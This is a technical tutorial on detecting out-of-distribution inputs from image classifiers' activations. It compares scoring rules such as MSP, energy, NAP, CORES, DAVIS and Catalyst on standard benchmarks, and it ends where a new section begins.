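# Combining activation scores to detect out-of-distribution inputs, and why near-distribution inputs are hard

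## Detecting unfamiliar inputs from a network's activations

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising, while a trained model is in use, that an input does not come from the distribution the model learned from. A classifier trained on pictures of animals has no correct answer for a picture of a car, yet it still divides a total probability of one among the animals. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, set out the task for neural networks and measured how misleading those probabilities can be. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the predicted digit had an average probability of 91%. A system that detects out-of-distribution inputs can pass them to a person or decline to answer.

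Inputs from the training distribution are called in-distribution (ID), and all others are called out-of-distribution (OOD). Many detectors distinguish the two using the classifier's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes. A single photograph produces many thousands of activations, but the detector must output one number, so it needs a rule for combining them, part of which is already built into the classifier.

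### From image to prediction

ResNet-50 is a 50-layer image classifier of the type introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015). When it classifies a photograph of a dog, its convolutional layers slide small learned filters across the image. Each filter is a channel, and its responses at all image positions form an activation map. *Recent Advances in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015) denotes the response of filter $k$ at position $(i,j)$ by $a_{i,j,k}$. After the last convolutional block, ResNet-50 has 2,048 maps of 7 × 7 positions each, or 100,352 numbers for one photograph, based on the layer sizes in *Identification of Star Clusters in M31 from PAndAS Images* (2025), an astronomy paper that uses the same network.

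The network then replaces each map by its mean, a step known as global average pooling (GAP):

$$h_k = \frac{1}{49}\sum_{i,j} a_{i,j,k}$$

*Network In Network* (2013) proposed global average pooling for classification. It adds no parameters that could overfit, and because it sums over positions, the result depends less on where an object appears in the image. It also loses information, since a map with one sharp peak can have the same mean as a map with a faint response everywhere. *DAVIS* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) therefore also uses each map's maximum or spread.

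The 2,048 means form the vector of penultimate features, $h$. The final layer takes a weighted sum of them for each class $c$, which gives that class's logit, and the softmax function turns the 1,000 logits into probabilities:

$$f_c = \sum_k w_{ck}h_k + b_c, \qquad p_c = \frac{e^{f_c}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}$$

The prediction is the class with the largest probability.

### A score and a threshold

A post-hoc detector leaves this classifier, called its backbone, unchanged. It computes a score $S(x)$ from the activations or logits for input $x$ and compares it with a threshold $\lambda$. With a familiarity score, which is high for ID inputs, the detector accepts $x$ as ID if $S(x) \ge \lambda$ and flags it as OOD otherwise. (Some papers use a deviation score, which is high for atypical inputs, and reverse the inequality.) The threshold is usually set so that the detector accepts 95% of ID images,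 which requires no OOD examples. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Don't Replace, Complement*, list this as a practical advantage of post-hoc detection, along with not having to retrain the classifier.

Three simple scores serve as baselines almost everywhere, and all of them need only the logits:

$$S_{\text{MSP}} = \max_c p_c, \qquad S_{\text{logit}} = \max_c f_c, \qquad S_{\text{energy}} = \log\sum_c e^{f_c}$$

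The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) proposed the maximum logit. The energy score comes from *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020). That paper defines "energy" with the opposite sign from the score used here, and uses negative energy as the familiarity score. Its formula also has a temperature parameter, set to 1 here.

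Invented logits for a classifier with three classes show how the scores differ.

| Image | Logits | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 4, 3 | 0.9995 | 12 | 12.0005 |
| B | 5, −3, −4 | 0.9995 | 5 | 5.0005 |
| C | 12, 12, 3 | 0.50 | 12 | 12.69 |

B's logits are each 7 lower than A's. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the two images get the same MSP, although the evidence for B's class is much weaker. Liu and colleagues show that the logarithm of the MSP equals the maximum logit minus the energy score. Both tend to be higher for ID images, so subtracting one from the other cancels much of the signal. They compare two real images using a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. A CIFAR-10 image got an MSP of 1.0 and an energy score of 11.19, while an image from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers,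 got 0.99 and 7.11.

Image C shows a different weakness of the MSP. Two classes have equally strong support, as might happen with two similar dog breeds, so the MSP falls to one half even though the image is familiar. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this happens often when a classifier has hundreds of fine-grained classes, because similar classes split the probability. The maximum logit is unaffected by the second class. The energy score rises slightly because of it, but exceeds the maximum logit by at most the logarithm of the number of classes, about 6.9 for 1,000 classes.

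### AUROC and FPR95

Researchers usually report AUROC and FPR95. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random ID input gets a higher familiarity score than a random OOD input. It is 50% for chance and 100% for perfect separation, and it does not require a threshold. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as ID when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better.

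Suppose a detector scores 20 ID images and 10 OOD images as follows.

| Group | Scores |
|---|---|
| ID (20 images) | eighteen between 8 and 12, one at 3, one at 2 |
| OOD (10 images) | 7, 6, 6, 5, 5, 4, 4, 1, 1, 0 |

There are 200 ways to pair an ID image with an OOD image. The eighteen high-scoring ID images outscore the OOD image in all 180 of their pairs, and the other two do so in three pairs each, so the AUROC is 186/200, or 93%. Accepting 95% of the ID images, or 19 of the 20, requires lowering the threshold to 3. Seven of the ten OOD images then pass as well, so the FPR95 is 70%. A threshold of 8 would accept 90% of the ID images and no OOD images, so the high FPR95 is due entirely to the two low-scoring ID images.

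Real detectors behave like this too. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Liu and colleagues, the MSP averaged an AUROC of 90.90% and an FPR95 of 51.04% over six OOD sets. Switching to the energy score raised the AUROC by about one point and cut the FPR95 to 33.01%. The two measures can also rank detectors differently. On a set of texture photographs, the energy score had a better FPR95 than the MSP (52.79% against 59.28%) but a worse AUROC (85.22% against 88.50%).

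Multiplying every score by −1 and swapping the two groups leaves AUROC unchanged, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, but FPR95 can change. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, treats OOD as the class to detect. It sets the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of OOD images, then measures the share of ID images wrongly flagged. With the invented scores, the detector has to catch all ten OOD images and wrongly flags two of the twenty ID images. FPR95 is therefore 10%, compared with 70% under the other definition. Below, FPR95 means the share of OOD images accepted.

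The choice of baseline matters more on some datasets than on others. Hendrycks and colleagues found that the MSP and the maximum logit had nearly the same AUROC on CIFAR-10 (90.08% and 90.22%). On Places365, a scene-recognition dataset with far more classes, the mean AUROC was 76.0% with the MSP and 85.8% with the maximum logit.

### New classes, changed appearance, and nearness

Semantic shift means that an input belongs to a class absent from the training data, such as a car shown to an animal classifier. Covariate shift means that an input belongs to a known class but looks different from the training data, such as a blurred dog or a dog in a painting. Zhang and colleagues count covariate-shifted images as ID because a person sorting dogs from cars would still call a blurred dog a dog. OOD detection in the standard sense therefore means detecting only semantic shift.

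Activation scores do not follow this division very well. Zhang and colleagues repeated their ImageNet tests with three more kinds of image added to the ID side: digitally corrupted photographs, artistic renditions such as sketches and cartoons, and newly collected ordinary photographs. The MSP's AUROC against the harder OOD sets fell from 76.02% to 60.79%, and most other detectors also lost more than ten points. A detector used with dirty cameras would therefore wrongly flag many images of familiar objects as OOD.

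Researchers divide inputs with semantic shift into near-OOD, whose classes closely resemble the training classes, and far-OOD, whose classes plainly do not. The division is a convention set by the choice of test sets, not by a measured distance. The first version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), called a dataset near if it differed from the ID data only in semantics, and far if it also had an obvious covariate shift. In version 1.5, Zhang and colleagues kept a content-based rule for CIFAR-10, counting pictures of other objects as near and digits, textures and scenes as far. They judged ImageNet's 1,000 classes too diverse for such a rule, so they grouped its test sets by how poorly existing detectors performed on them. Some gap between near-OOD and far-OOD results on ImageNet therefore follows from how the groups were formed.

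### The standard test sets

Most large-scale experiments use ImageNet-1K, which has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, as the in-distribution data. Zhang and colleagues test on 45,000 of its validation images and reserve 5,000 for tuning. They compare these images with five out-of-distribution collections, which are still used in recent work such as Shin and Kim and *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026).

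NINCO, one of the five, was created because the others contained more images of ImageNet-1K objects than researchers had assumed. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, call an image OOD only if no ImageNet-1K object appears anywhere in it, even in the background. They checked 400 random images from each of the common test sets and found many that fail this condition. The last column below gives their estimates.

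| Test set | Group | Images | Content | Images that are really ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | near | 49,000 | 980 classes from the larger ImageNet-21K | 41.6% |
| NINCO | near | 5,879 | 64 classes, every image checked by hand | none, by design |
| iNaturalist | far | 10,000 | 110 plant species | 2.5% |
| Textures | far | 5,640 | 47 patterns, such as "striped" | 25.6% |
| OpenImage-O | far | 17,632 | varied photographs from Open Images | 4.9% |

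Some OOD classes overlap with ID classes, as with SSB-hard's rainbow lorikeet class and the lorikeets already in ImageNet-1K. In other cases, an ID object happens to appear in an OOD image, as with the zebras among the striped textures. Both kinds of overlap penalise good classifiers. Bitterwolf and colleagues show a picture of an empty desert road with a pole beside it. A strong classifier confidently labels the pole, which is an ImageNet class, and the evaluation counts this as a mistake, while a weaker network that misses the pole returns low confidence and is scored as correct.

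If 41.6% of SSB-hard's images are really ID, even a perfect detector that scored them like any other ID image would have an AUROC of only about 79% (all of the remaining 58.4%, plus half of the 41.6%). This is a rough bound based on a sample of 400 images, but it makes NINCO the safer guide to near-OOD performance.

At smaller scale, the usual near-OOD test uses CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100, which has 100 other classes, as OOD. Both datasets come from the same pool of tiny web images, so a detector gets little help from image style and has to respond to the change of class. Zhang and colleagues add Tiny ImageNet as a second near-OOD set and also run the test in reverse, with CIFAR-100 as ID.

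### Comparing figures between papers

Two papers can both report "AUROC on ImageNet with ResNet-50" but use different checkpoints (the weights a training run produces), and the choice of checkpoint affects detection a good deal. Zhang and colleagues tested ASH, a detector that removes most activations in a late layer and simplifies the rest. With a standard ResNet-50, ASH beat the MSP on near-OOD images by about two points, 78.17% to 76.02%. Training the same architecture with AugMix, which blends distorted copies into the training images, raised ASH's score to 82.16%, a larger gain than switching from the MSP to ASH had given.

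A different architecture can even change the ranking of the scores. Shin and Kim report that on the far-OOD sets with ResNet-50, the energy score has an AUROC of 89.47% and the MSP 85.23%. With ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, the energy score's AUROC drops to 78.98%, below the MSP's 86.04%.

Test sets vary as well. Zhang and colleagues charted the evaluations in more than 100 papers and found no consistent pattern in the datasets used. Some datasets included images with resizing artefacts that make detection trivial, and some methods had been tuned on the same OOD data used to test them. More careful work also departs from the standard list. Hassan and colleagues add two scene collections, SUN and Places, to their far-OOD average, and add ImageNet-O to the near-OOD group. Bitterwolf and colleagues found ID objects in 59.5% of the images they sampled from the commonly used Places subset, and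 ImageNet-O consists of images chosen because a ResNet-50 classified them with high confidence. An average that includes either set is not comparable with one that leaves them out. Meaningful comparisons come from single studies that run rival scores on the same checkpoint and the same images.

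## Average, maximum and spread within a channel

Global average pooling keeps one number from each activation map, and very different maps can share that number. Suppose a classifier knows dogs but not wolves, and one of its channels responds to pointed ears. Here are invented 3 × 3 maps from that channel for photographs of a dog, some gravel and a wolf:

$$\text{dog}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&9&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad \text{gravel}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad \text{wolf}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&8&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

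The dog's ear produces one strong response. Gravel contains no ear but causes a faint response everywhere. The wolf's ear looks so much like a dog's that the response is almost as strong.

| Photograph | Group | Mean | Maximum | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | ID | 1 | 9 | 2.83 |
| Gravel | far-OOD | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wolf | near-OOD | 0.89 | 8 | 2.51 |

The dog and the gravel have the same average, but their maximums and standard deviations are clearly different. Neither of these two statistics helps much with the wolf. Its map is the dog's map multiplied by 8/9, so all three statistics fall by the same proportion. Another photograph of a dog could easily have a peak of 7, so a threshold that rejects the wolf would reject that dog too.

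The statistics also differ in how they depend on an object's size. If $k$ of a map's $N$ positions have the value $a$ and the rest are zero, the mean $\mu$, maximum $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ are

$$\mu=\frac{k}{N}a,\qquad m=a,\qquad \sigma=a\sqrt{\frac{k}{N}\left(1-\frac{k}{N}\right)}$$

The maximum does not depend on how much of the map the pattern covers. The standard deviation grows until the pattern covers half the map, then shrinks to zero as the pattern fills it. A close-up of a familiar object can therefore have the same standard deviation as gravel, although its mean is much higher. If only one position on a 7 × 7 map responds, with activation $a$, the mean is 0.02$a$, the standard deviation 0.14$a$ and the maximum $a$. The standard deviation is about seven times as sensitive to a single position as the mean and about a seventh as sensitive as the maximum.

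### The argument for the maximum

Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Neural Activation Prior* that a high maximum activation within a channel is a sign of an in-distribution image. On their account, each channel of a trained network detects some pattern from the training data, and a few positions respond strongly where that pattern appears. An OOD image lacks the pattern and produces only weak, scattered activations. The two kinds of activation map can have the same mean (1.15 in their illustration), but their maximums differ.

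There is good evidence that in-distribution images produce stronger local responses than out-of-distribution images near the end of a network. Wan and colleagues plotted the maximum against the mean for one channel of a DenseNet, a convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10. At the same mean, CIFAR-10 images had clearly higher maxima than texture photographs, and most other channels showed the same pattern. In *CORES*, Tang, Hou and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 images produced higher peaks in a late layer of a ResNet-18 than images of house numbers or scenes did.

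The pattern does not hold in earlier layers. When Wan and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 with scene photographs at four depths, the two groups overlapped in the early layers and separated better in later ones. *Catalyst* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues), a companion paper to *DAVIS*, reports the same for a ResNet-50, where only the last of the four stages separated ID from OOD images well. Both papers attribute this to early channels responding to edges, colours and simple textures, which all natural images contain.

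The claim that unfamiliar images give weak, diffuse responses has weaker support. It fits textures, which have no single object to produce a peak, though Wan and colleagues only speculate that textures cause faint noise over the whole map. A photograph of a street or a kitchen contains many objects, and those similar to objects in the training classes can produce sharp local peaks. The *Catalyst* paper also notes that OOD images can produce extreme values in some channels, so its detector caps them.

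The claim is wrong for the near-OOD images that matter most. A wolf has ears, fur and a muzzle, so channels that learned those patterns from dogs also respond strongly and locally to the wolf.

### A larger gap does not guarantee better separation

Even if ID images have higher peaks on average, the maximum need not be a better score than the mean. Hassan and colleagues support *DAVIS* with a statistical analysis based on the gap between the average ID value and the average OOD value of a feature:

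$$\Delta_h=\mathbb{E}[h(x_{\text{in}})]-\mathbb{E}[h(x_{\text{out}})]$$

With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and texture photographs as the OOD set, they find that most channels have a higher mean, maximum and standard deviation for ID images. Adding the standard deviation to the mean therefore widens the average gap between ID and OOD images. They also find that the gap in maxima is wider than the gap in means.

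How well a channel's mean or maximum separates ID from OOD images depends on the gap between the two groups relative to the variation within each group. Maxima are larger than means, so the gap may be larger too, but they may also vary more from image to image. Suppose a channel's mean is typically 1.0 for ID images and 0.6 for OOD images, with a standard deviation of 0.2 across the images in each group, and its maximum is typically 9 for ID images and 6 for OOD images, with a standard deviation of 5. Switching from the mean to the maximum increases the gap from 0.4 to 3, but if the values follow normal distributions, the AUROC falls from 92% to 66%.

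Hassan and colleagues then argue that a wider gap in the features leads to a wider gap in the logits. Their proof assumes that the weights leading to each class have a non-negative sum and that the gap increases equally in every channel. In practice, the increase differs between channels and many weights are negative, so a large increase in a channel with a negative weight can narrow the gap in a logit.

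They justify the assumption about the weights by pointing out that adding a positive constant to every weight leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. However, adding a constant $d$ to every weight raises every logit, and so the energy score, by $d\sum_k h_k$, which differs from image to image. The analysis makes an improvement plausible but doesn't guarantee one, so experiments have to show whether these statistics help.

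### Neural Activation Prior: the peak relative to the mean

Wan and colleagues treat a channel's maximum as signal and its mean as noise. Their score, named Neural Activation Prior (NAP), averages the squared ratio over all $C$ channels:

$$S_{\text{NAP}}=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{k=1}^{C}\left(\frac{m_k}{\mu_k+\epsilon}\right)^2$$

The constant $\epsilon$, set to 1, prevents division by zero. For the single channel in the example, the dog scores 20.25, the gravel 0.25 and the wolf 17.9. Without $\epsilon$, the dog and the wolf would score the same, because multiplying a map by a constant does not change the ratio of its maximum to its mean. If a near-OOD image differs from a familiar one mainly by activating the same channels a little less, this ratio removes most of the difference.

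NAP is meant to supplement other detectors. Wan and colleagues combine it with the energy score as $S_{\text{energy}}^{\,w}\,S_{\text{NAP}}^{\,1-w}$, choosing the weight $w$ separately for each detector and dataset. On ImageNet, with MobileNetV2 (a small convolutional network), this lowered the energy score's average FPR95 over four far-OOD sets from 62.39% to 34.12%. Adding NAP to ASH, a stronger baseline, lowered the average from 35.66% to 29.86%.

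The results for individual test sets fit the doubts about diffuse responses.

| OOD set | Energy score | Energy score with NAP |
|---|---|---|
| Textures | 58.05 | 11.74 |
| iNaturalist (plants) | 59.50 | 29.90 |
| SUN (scenes) | 62.65 | 39.69 |
| Places (scenes) | 69.37 | 55.17 |

*FPR95 in percent, from Wan and colleagues; lower is better.*

The gain is 46 points on textures and 14 on Places. When Wan and colleagues added NAP to ReAct, a detector that caps unusually large features, the FPR95 on Places rose from 51.56% to 53.32%.

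They also adapted the idea to ViT-B/16, which classifies from a special token instead of averaging over positions. They used the largest attention weight from that token to any other. The mean adds no information because attention weights always sum to one. This lowered the energy score's FPR95 from 67.40% to 59.85%, a much smaller improvement than on the convolutional network.

### CORES: the highest and lowest responses

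After a convolution, most classifiers apply a function such as ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. CORES also uses the negative responses, because Tang and colleagues found that familiar images tend to produce both higher peaks and lower troughs than OOD images.

For the peaks, they take each channel's maximum, subtract a threshold $\tau^+$, set negative results to zero and average over channels. They also compute the share of channels whose maximum exceeds the threshold:

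$$M^+=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{k=1}^{C}\max(m_k-\tau^+,\,0),\qquad F^+=\frac{1}{C}\,\#\{k: m_k>\tau^+\}$$

$M^-$ and $F^-$ do the same for minima that fall below a second threshold. The score for a layer multiplies all four, with far more weight on magnitude than on frequency:

$$S=(M^+M^-)^{10}\,F^+F^-$$

With a threshold of 5, the peaks in the example contribute 4 for the dog, 0 for the gravel and 3 for the wolf. The threshold removes faint responses and enlarges the relative difference between the dog and the wolf. But it also enlarges the relative differences among dogs, and a dog with a peak of 7 contributes only 2.

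CORES does very well on far-OOD images. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, its FPR95 averaged 5.09% over five OOD sets, compared with 25.06% for the next best detector that Tang and colleagues tested. The margins were smaller on ImageNet. With VGG-16, an older convolutional network, CORES had an FPR95 of 31.89% and the runner-up had 37.63%.

It is hard to say how much of this comes from using extremes, because CORES also selects the channels most closely connected to the highest- and lowest-scoring classes and averages scores from four or five layers. Tang and colleagues tested parts of the score separately, using a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10. The full score had an FPR95 of 3.25%, and the reduced versions had between 3.81% and 6.33%. The magnitudes mattered more than the frequencies. None of these versions replaced the extremes with channel means.

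### DAVIS: replacing the mean

DAVIS makes a simpler change that allows a direct comparison. It computes a new feature for each channel and passes the new features to an existing detector, in one of two forms:

$$h_k=m_k\qquad\text{or}\qquad h_k=\mu_k+\gamma\sigma_k$$

The maximum-only form amounts to replacing average pooling with max pooling after training. In the other form, $\gamma$ controls how much the spread counts. Hassan and colleagues set it to 3 for the CIFAR networks, 0.5 for older convolutional networks on ImageNet, and 2 for newer architectures.

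The paper reports its improvements as relative reductions, which can look larger than they are. For example, the 7.92% reduction on ImageNet with ResNet-50 is a fall in FPR95 from 24.76% to 22.80%, or about two percentage points. The table below gives absolute values. DICE keeps only the final-layer weights that contribute most to each class, SCALE multiplies the features by a factor based on how concentrated the activations are, and KNN measures the distance from an image's features to those of its nearest neighbours in the training set.

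| ID data | Backbone | Detector | Mean | Maximum | Mean + $\gamma\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | DICE | 30.92 | 10.46 | 13.49 |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-101 | DICE | 14.51 | 8.33 | 8.32 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | DICE | 56.90 | 33.38 | 36.19 |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet-101 | DICE | 44.91 | 38.32 | 33.04 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | SCALE | 24.76 | 25.12 | 22.80 |
| ImageNet | DenseNet-121 | SCALE | 36.09 | 29.66 | 30.27 |
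| ImageNet | EfficientNet-B0 | SCALE | 98.68 | 55.64 | 46.99 |
| ImageNet | Swin-B | KNN | 69.14 | 66.67 | 37.17 |
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt-B | KNN | 67.21 | 80.67 | 39.43 |

*Average FPR95 in percent on far-OOD sets, from Hassan and colleagues; lower is better.*

The maximum cuts the FPR95 by two thirds on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, does not help SCALE on ImageNet with ResNet-50, and makes KNN clearly worse on ConvNeXt-B. Mean plus spread improves on the mean in every row. Hassan and colleagues recommend it because it generalises better, and they found that combining all three statistics added almost nothing.

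The ResNet-50 average combines improvements on some datasets with losses on others. Switching from means to maxima lowered SCALE's FPR95 from 14.56% to 9.52% on textures and from 36.23% to 34.48% on the varied photographs of OpenImage-O. The switch raised FPR95 on plants (10.37% to 13.26%) and on both scene collections, SUN (25.78% to 27.79%) and Places (36.86% to 40.56%). Texture photographs benefited most, as they did with NAP.

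Some of DAVIS's largest gains are over detectors that were failing. On EfficientNet-B0, SCALE accepted 98.68% of OOD images, and DAVIS improved on it by about 52 points. The best alternative on that network was ReAct, with an FPR95 of 59.11%, and the improvement over it is about 12 points. On Swin-B, a transformer that averages over positions at the end, the best earlier detector had an FPR95 of 49.62%, and the gain is also about 12 points. Hassan and colleagues report that a rival detector, AdaSCALE, beat DAVIS by 4.52 points on ResNet-50.

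### Noisy peaks and weights trained on means

The maximum is less reliable than the spread, plausibly because a single position determines it. Suppose each of the 49 positions on a 7 × 7 map has a 1% chance of an accidental strong response to an unfamiliar image. If the positions were independent, at least one would respond strongly 39% of the time. The true figure would be lower because neighbouring positions cover overlapping parts of the image. When an accidental response occurs, the maximum equals that response, while the mean includes only 1/49 of it.

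Another objection to replacing each channel's mean with its maximum is that the final layer learned its weights from means. The ratio of maximum to mean differs between channels and images, so a channel with one sharp peak gains influence over a channel with a broad response, and training never adjusted the weights for that. If the ratio were constant, the replacement would mostly rescale the logits, and the ranking of images by maximum logit would change little.

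DAVIS uses the original features for the prediction and the modified ones only for the OOD score, so it loses no classification accuracy. However, the OOD score still depends on applying weights to the modified features, which they were not trained on.

The mismatch cannot explain the failure on ConvNeXt-B, because KNN compares features directly and does not use the final layer. Noisy maxima are a more likely cause, since an accidental peak in any channel changes the distance between two images. Hassan and colleagues point to differences in normalisation and activation functions to explain why standard detectors do badly on newer architectures, but they do not isolate why the maximum does worse than the mean on ConvNeXt-B.

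### Catalyst: testing whether pooling is the problem

Catalyst does not apply the final layer's weights to maxima or spreads. It takes one statistic $s_k$ from each channel, caps it at a value $c$, sums over channels, and multiplies an existing score, such as the energy score, by the result:

$$S_{\text{new}}(x)=S(x)\sum_{k}\min(s_k(x),\,c)$$

The cap limits the influence of extreme responses to OOD images, but it can also remove useful differences. With a cap of 5, the maxima in the example become 5 for the dog, 1 for the gravel and 5 for the wolf, so the maximum cannot distinguish the dog from the wolf.

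The statistic can be the standard deviation, the maximum or the mean. Including the mean helps test whether the gains come from information that pooling discards. If they do, the mean should help much less than the other two.

| Statistic | CIFAR-10, energy | CIFAR-10, KNN | ImageNet, energy | ImageNet, KNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.50 | 31.02 | 57.48 | 64.05 |
| Mean | 24.85 | 25.54 | 28.42 | 31.11 |
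| Standard deviation | 17.72 | 16.87 | 29.75 | 39.85 |
| Maximum | 16.59 | 15.62 | 29.89 | 39.60 |

*Average FPR95 in percent on far-OOD sets, from the Catalyst experiments of Hassan and colleagues, with ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 for ImageNet; lower is better.*

The maximum and the standard deviation are clearly better than the mean on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet the mean is slightly better with the energy score and much better with KNN. The ImageNet gains on this network come from adding a capped measure of overall activation strength, which the original scores do not use in that form. They cannot come mainly from recovering discarded information, because average pooling already keeps the mean. With the energy score, the choice of statistic makes almost no difference on ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121, but on MobileNetV2 the maximum is better than the mean (33.15% against 36.71%).

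Hassan and colleagues also tried the median in both papers, and it performed badly, possibly because a local pattern usually covers less than half of a map and so does not affect the median much. In the example, the median is 0 for the dog, 0 for the wolf and 1 for the gravel, so a score that treats high values as familiar would rate the gravel as most familiar.

### Results on near-OOD images

The improvements are much smaller when the OOD classes resemble the training classes. In the CORES experiments with ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, the gap to the next best detector was about 20 points on far-OOD images. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, the gap was under three points (47.39% against 50.04%), and the best AUROC rose only from 90.03% to 90.25%. Hassan and colleagues describe Catalyst's near-OOD gains over SCALE as marginal and suggest that the late-layer features of the two datasets are too similar.

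DAVIS shows the same pattern on CIFAR-10. SCALE with ResNet-18 had an average FPR95 of 49.81% over CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The maximum lowered this to 44.63%, and mean plus spread lowered it to 45.34%. The AUROC stayed between 90% and 91%. With DenseNet-101 and a wide ResNet, the maximum was slightly worse than the mean, but mean plus spread lowered the FPR95 by two to four points.

The DAVIS paper probably mislabels the ResNet-50 rows in its near-OOD table for ImageNet. The table labels them as DAVIS combined with KNN, but the text compares them with SCALE. On SSB-hard, their FPR95 values of 78.16% and 80.18% are also much closer to SCALE's 78.11% than to the 92.77% for KNN alone. The paper also combines DAVIS with SCALE in its main far-OOD results for this network. The table below therefore labels these rows as DAVIS combined with SCALE.

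| Features given to SCALE | SSB-hard | NINCO | ImageNet-O | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 78.11 | 61.42 | 95.10 | 78.21 |
| Maximum | 80.18 | 63.58 | 83.70 | 75.82 |
| Mean + $\gamma\sigma$ | 78.16 | 60.48 | 90.35 | 76.33 |

*FPR95 in percent for ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, from Hassan and colleagues; lower is better.*

Neither form of DAVIS improves the result on SSB-hard. On NINCO, the cleaner test, mean plus spread gains about one point and the maximum loses two. Nearly all of the average gain comes from ImageNet-O, whose images were chosen to fool a ResNet-50. Without that set, the average is 69.8% with the mean, 71.9% with the maximum and 69.3% with mean plus spread.

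Results are more encouraging on newer architectures. With KNN on Swin-B, adding spread to the mean lowered the FPR95 from 77.46% to 50.56% on NINCO and from 88.67% to 75.42% on SSB-hard. On ConvNeXt-B, the FPR95 on NINCO fell from 75.71% to 60.28%. These gains on images with no known ID objects suggest that the spread within a channel can carry information about near-OOD inputs on some networks. But the best of these detectors still accepts about half of the NINCO images, and AUROC on SSB-hard improved much less than FPR95, rising only from 70.34% to 70.81% on ConvNeXt-B.

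### Tuning on damaged images

All four detectors have settings that are chosen without real OOD images. To choose $\gamma$ in DAVIS and the cap in Catalyst, Hassan and colleagues add random noise to the pixels of ID validation images and treat the results as OOD. Wan and colleagues use noise and several kinds of blur to choose NAP's weight, and Tang and colleagues set the CORES thresholds using images of pure noise.

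This seems to work for far-OOD detection. In the DAVIS experiments, performance improved as $\gamma$ rose from zero and then levelled off, so the exact value mattered little. Values chosen for ImageNet also beat the baselines on CIFAR, although values tuned for CIFAR did better.

Damaged images are a poor substitute for near-OOD images when choosing $\gamma$. A noisy photograph of a dog is still ID under the usual definition. Noise may also weaken the sharp response to the dog's ear, while a clean photograph of a wolf produces nearly the full response. A value of $\gamma$ that separates clean dogs from noisy ones may therefore do little to separate dogs from wolves.

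## Combining evidence across channels and layers

Pooling leaves one number per channel, and a detector still has to reduce hundreds or thousands of these numbers to a single score. Taking the maximum activation gives a familiarity score, which is high when some learned feature responds strongly. A high value has the opposite meaning if the detector instead takes the maximum of the units' deviations from their usual values, because this deviation score is high when some unit behaves abnormally.

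The two can disagree about the same input. Suppose that on photographs of dogs an ear unit has an average activation of 8 and a standard deviation of 2, while a second unit is nearly silent, with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. A photograph of a wolf activates them at 9 and 1.2. The largest activation is 9, higher than for a typical dog, so the familiarity score accepts the wolf. Subtracting each unit's average $\mu_i$ from its activation $a_i$ and dividing by its standard deviation $\sigma_i$ gives the deviations:

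$$z_i=\frac{a_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

The deviations are 0.5 for the ear unit and 7 for the other unit. A deviation of 7 would be extremely unusual for a dog, so the deviation score flags the wolf as out-of-distribution.

The raw maximum also rarely reflects units with typically small activations, because the ear unit almost always has the largest value. Standardising puts all units on the same scale.

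### The rules

Most ways of combining $p$ deviations are variations on five formulas, which apply in the same way to channels, layers or text tokens.

| Rule | Formula | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | $\sum_i z_i$ | many units shifting in the same direction |
| Norm | $\sqrt{\sum_i z_i^2}$ | deviations in either direction |
| Weighted sum | $\sum_i w_i z_i$ | shifts in units with large weights |
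| Log-sum-exp | $\log\sum_i e^{z_i}$ | mostly the largest deviations |
| Maximum | $\max_i z_i$ | the single largest deviation |

Log-sum-exp, which the energy score applies to logits, is a soft maximum.

Other detectors convert each deviation into a p-value, the probability that an ID input would produce a value at least as extreme. Low p-values therefore indicate atypical inputs. With $m$ p-values sorted from smallest to largest, $q_{(1)}\le\dots\le q_{(m)}$, two classical statistics combine them:

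$$T_{\text{Simes}}=\min_i \frac{m}{i}\,q_{(i)},\qquad T_{\text{Fisher}}=-2\sum_i \ln q_i$$

A low Simes value or a high Fisher value is evidence against the input being ID. If the p-values are independent, the Simes value is a valid p-value, and comparing the Fisher value with a chi-squared distribution with $2m$ degrees of freedom also gives one. A hypothetical example with two layers of four channels each shows how the two methods differ.

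| P-values of the four channels | Simes | Fisher, as a p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.075 |
| 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.0015 |

Simes gives the lower p-value when one channel is clearly abnormal. Fisher gives a far lower one when all four are mildly abnormal.

### One large shift or many small ones

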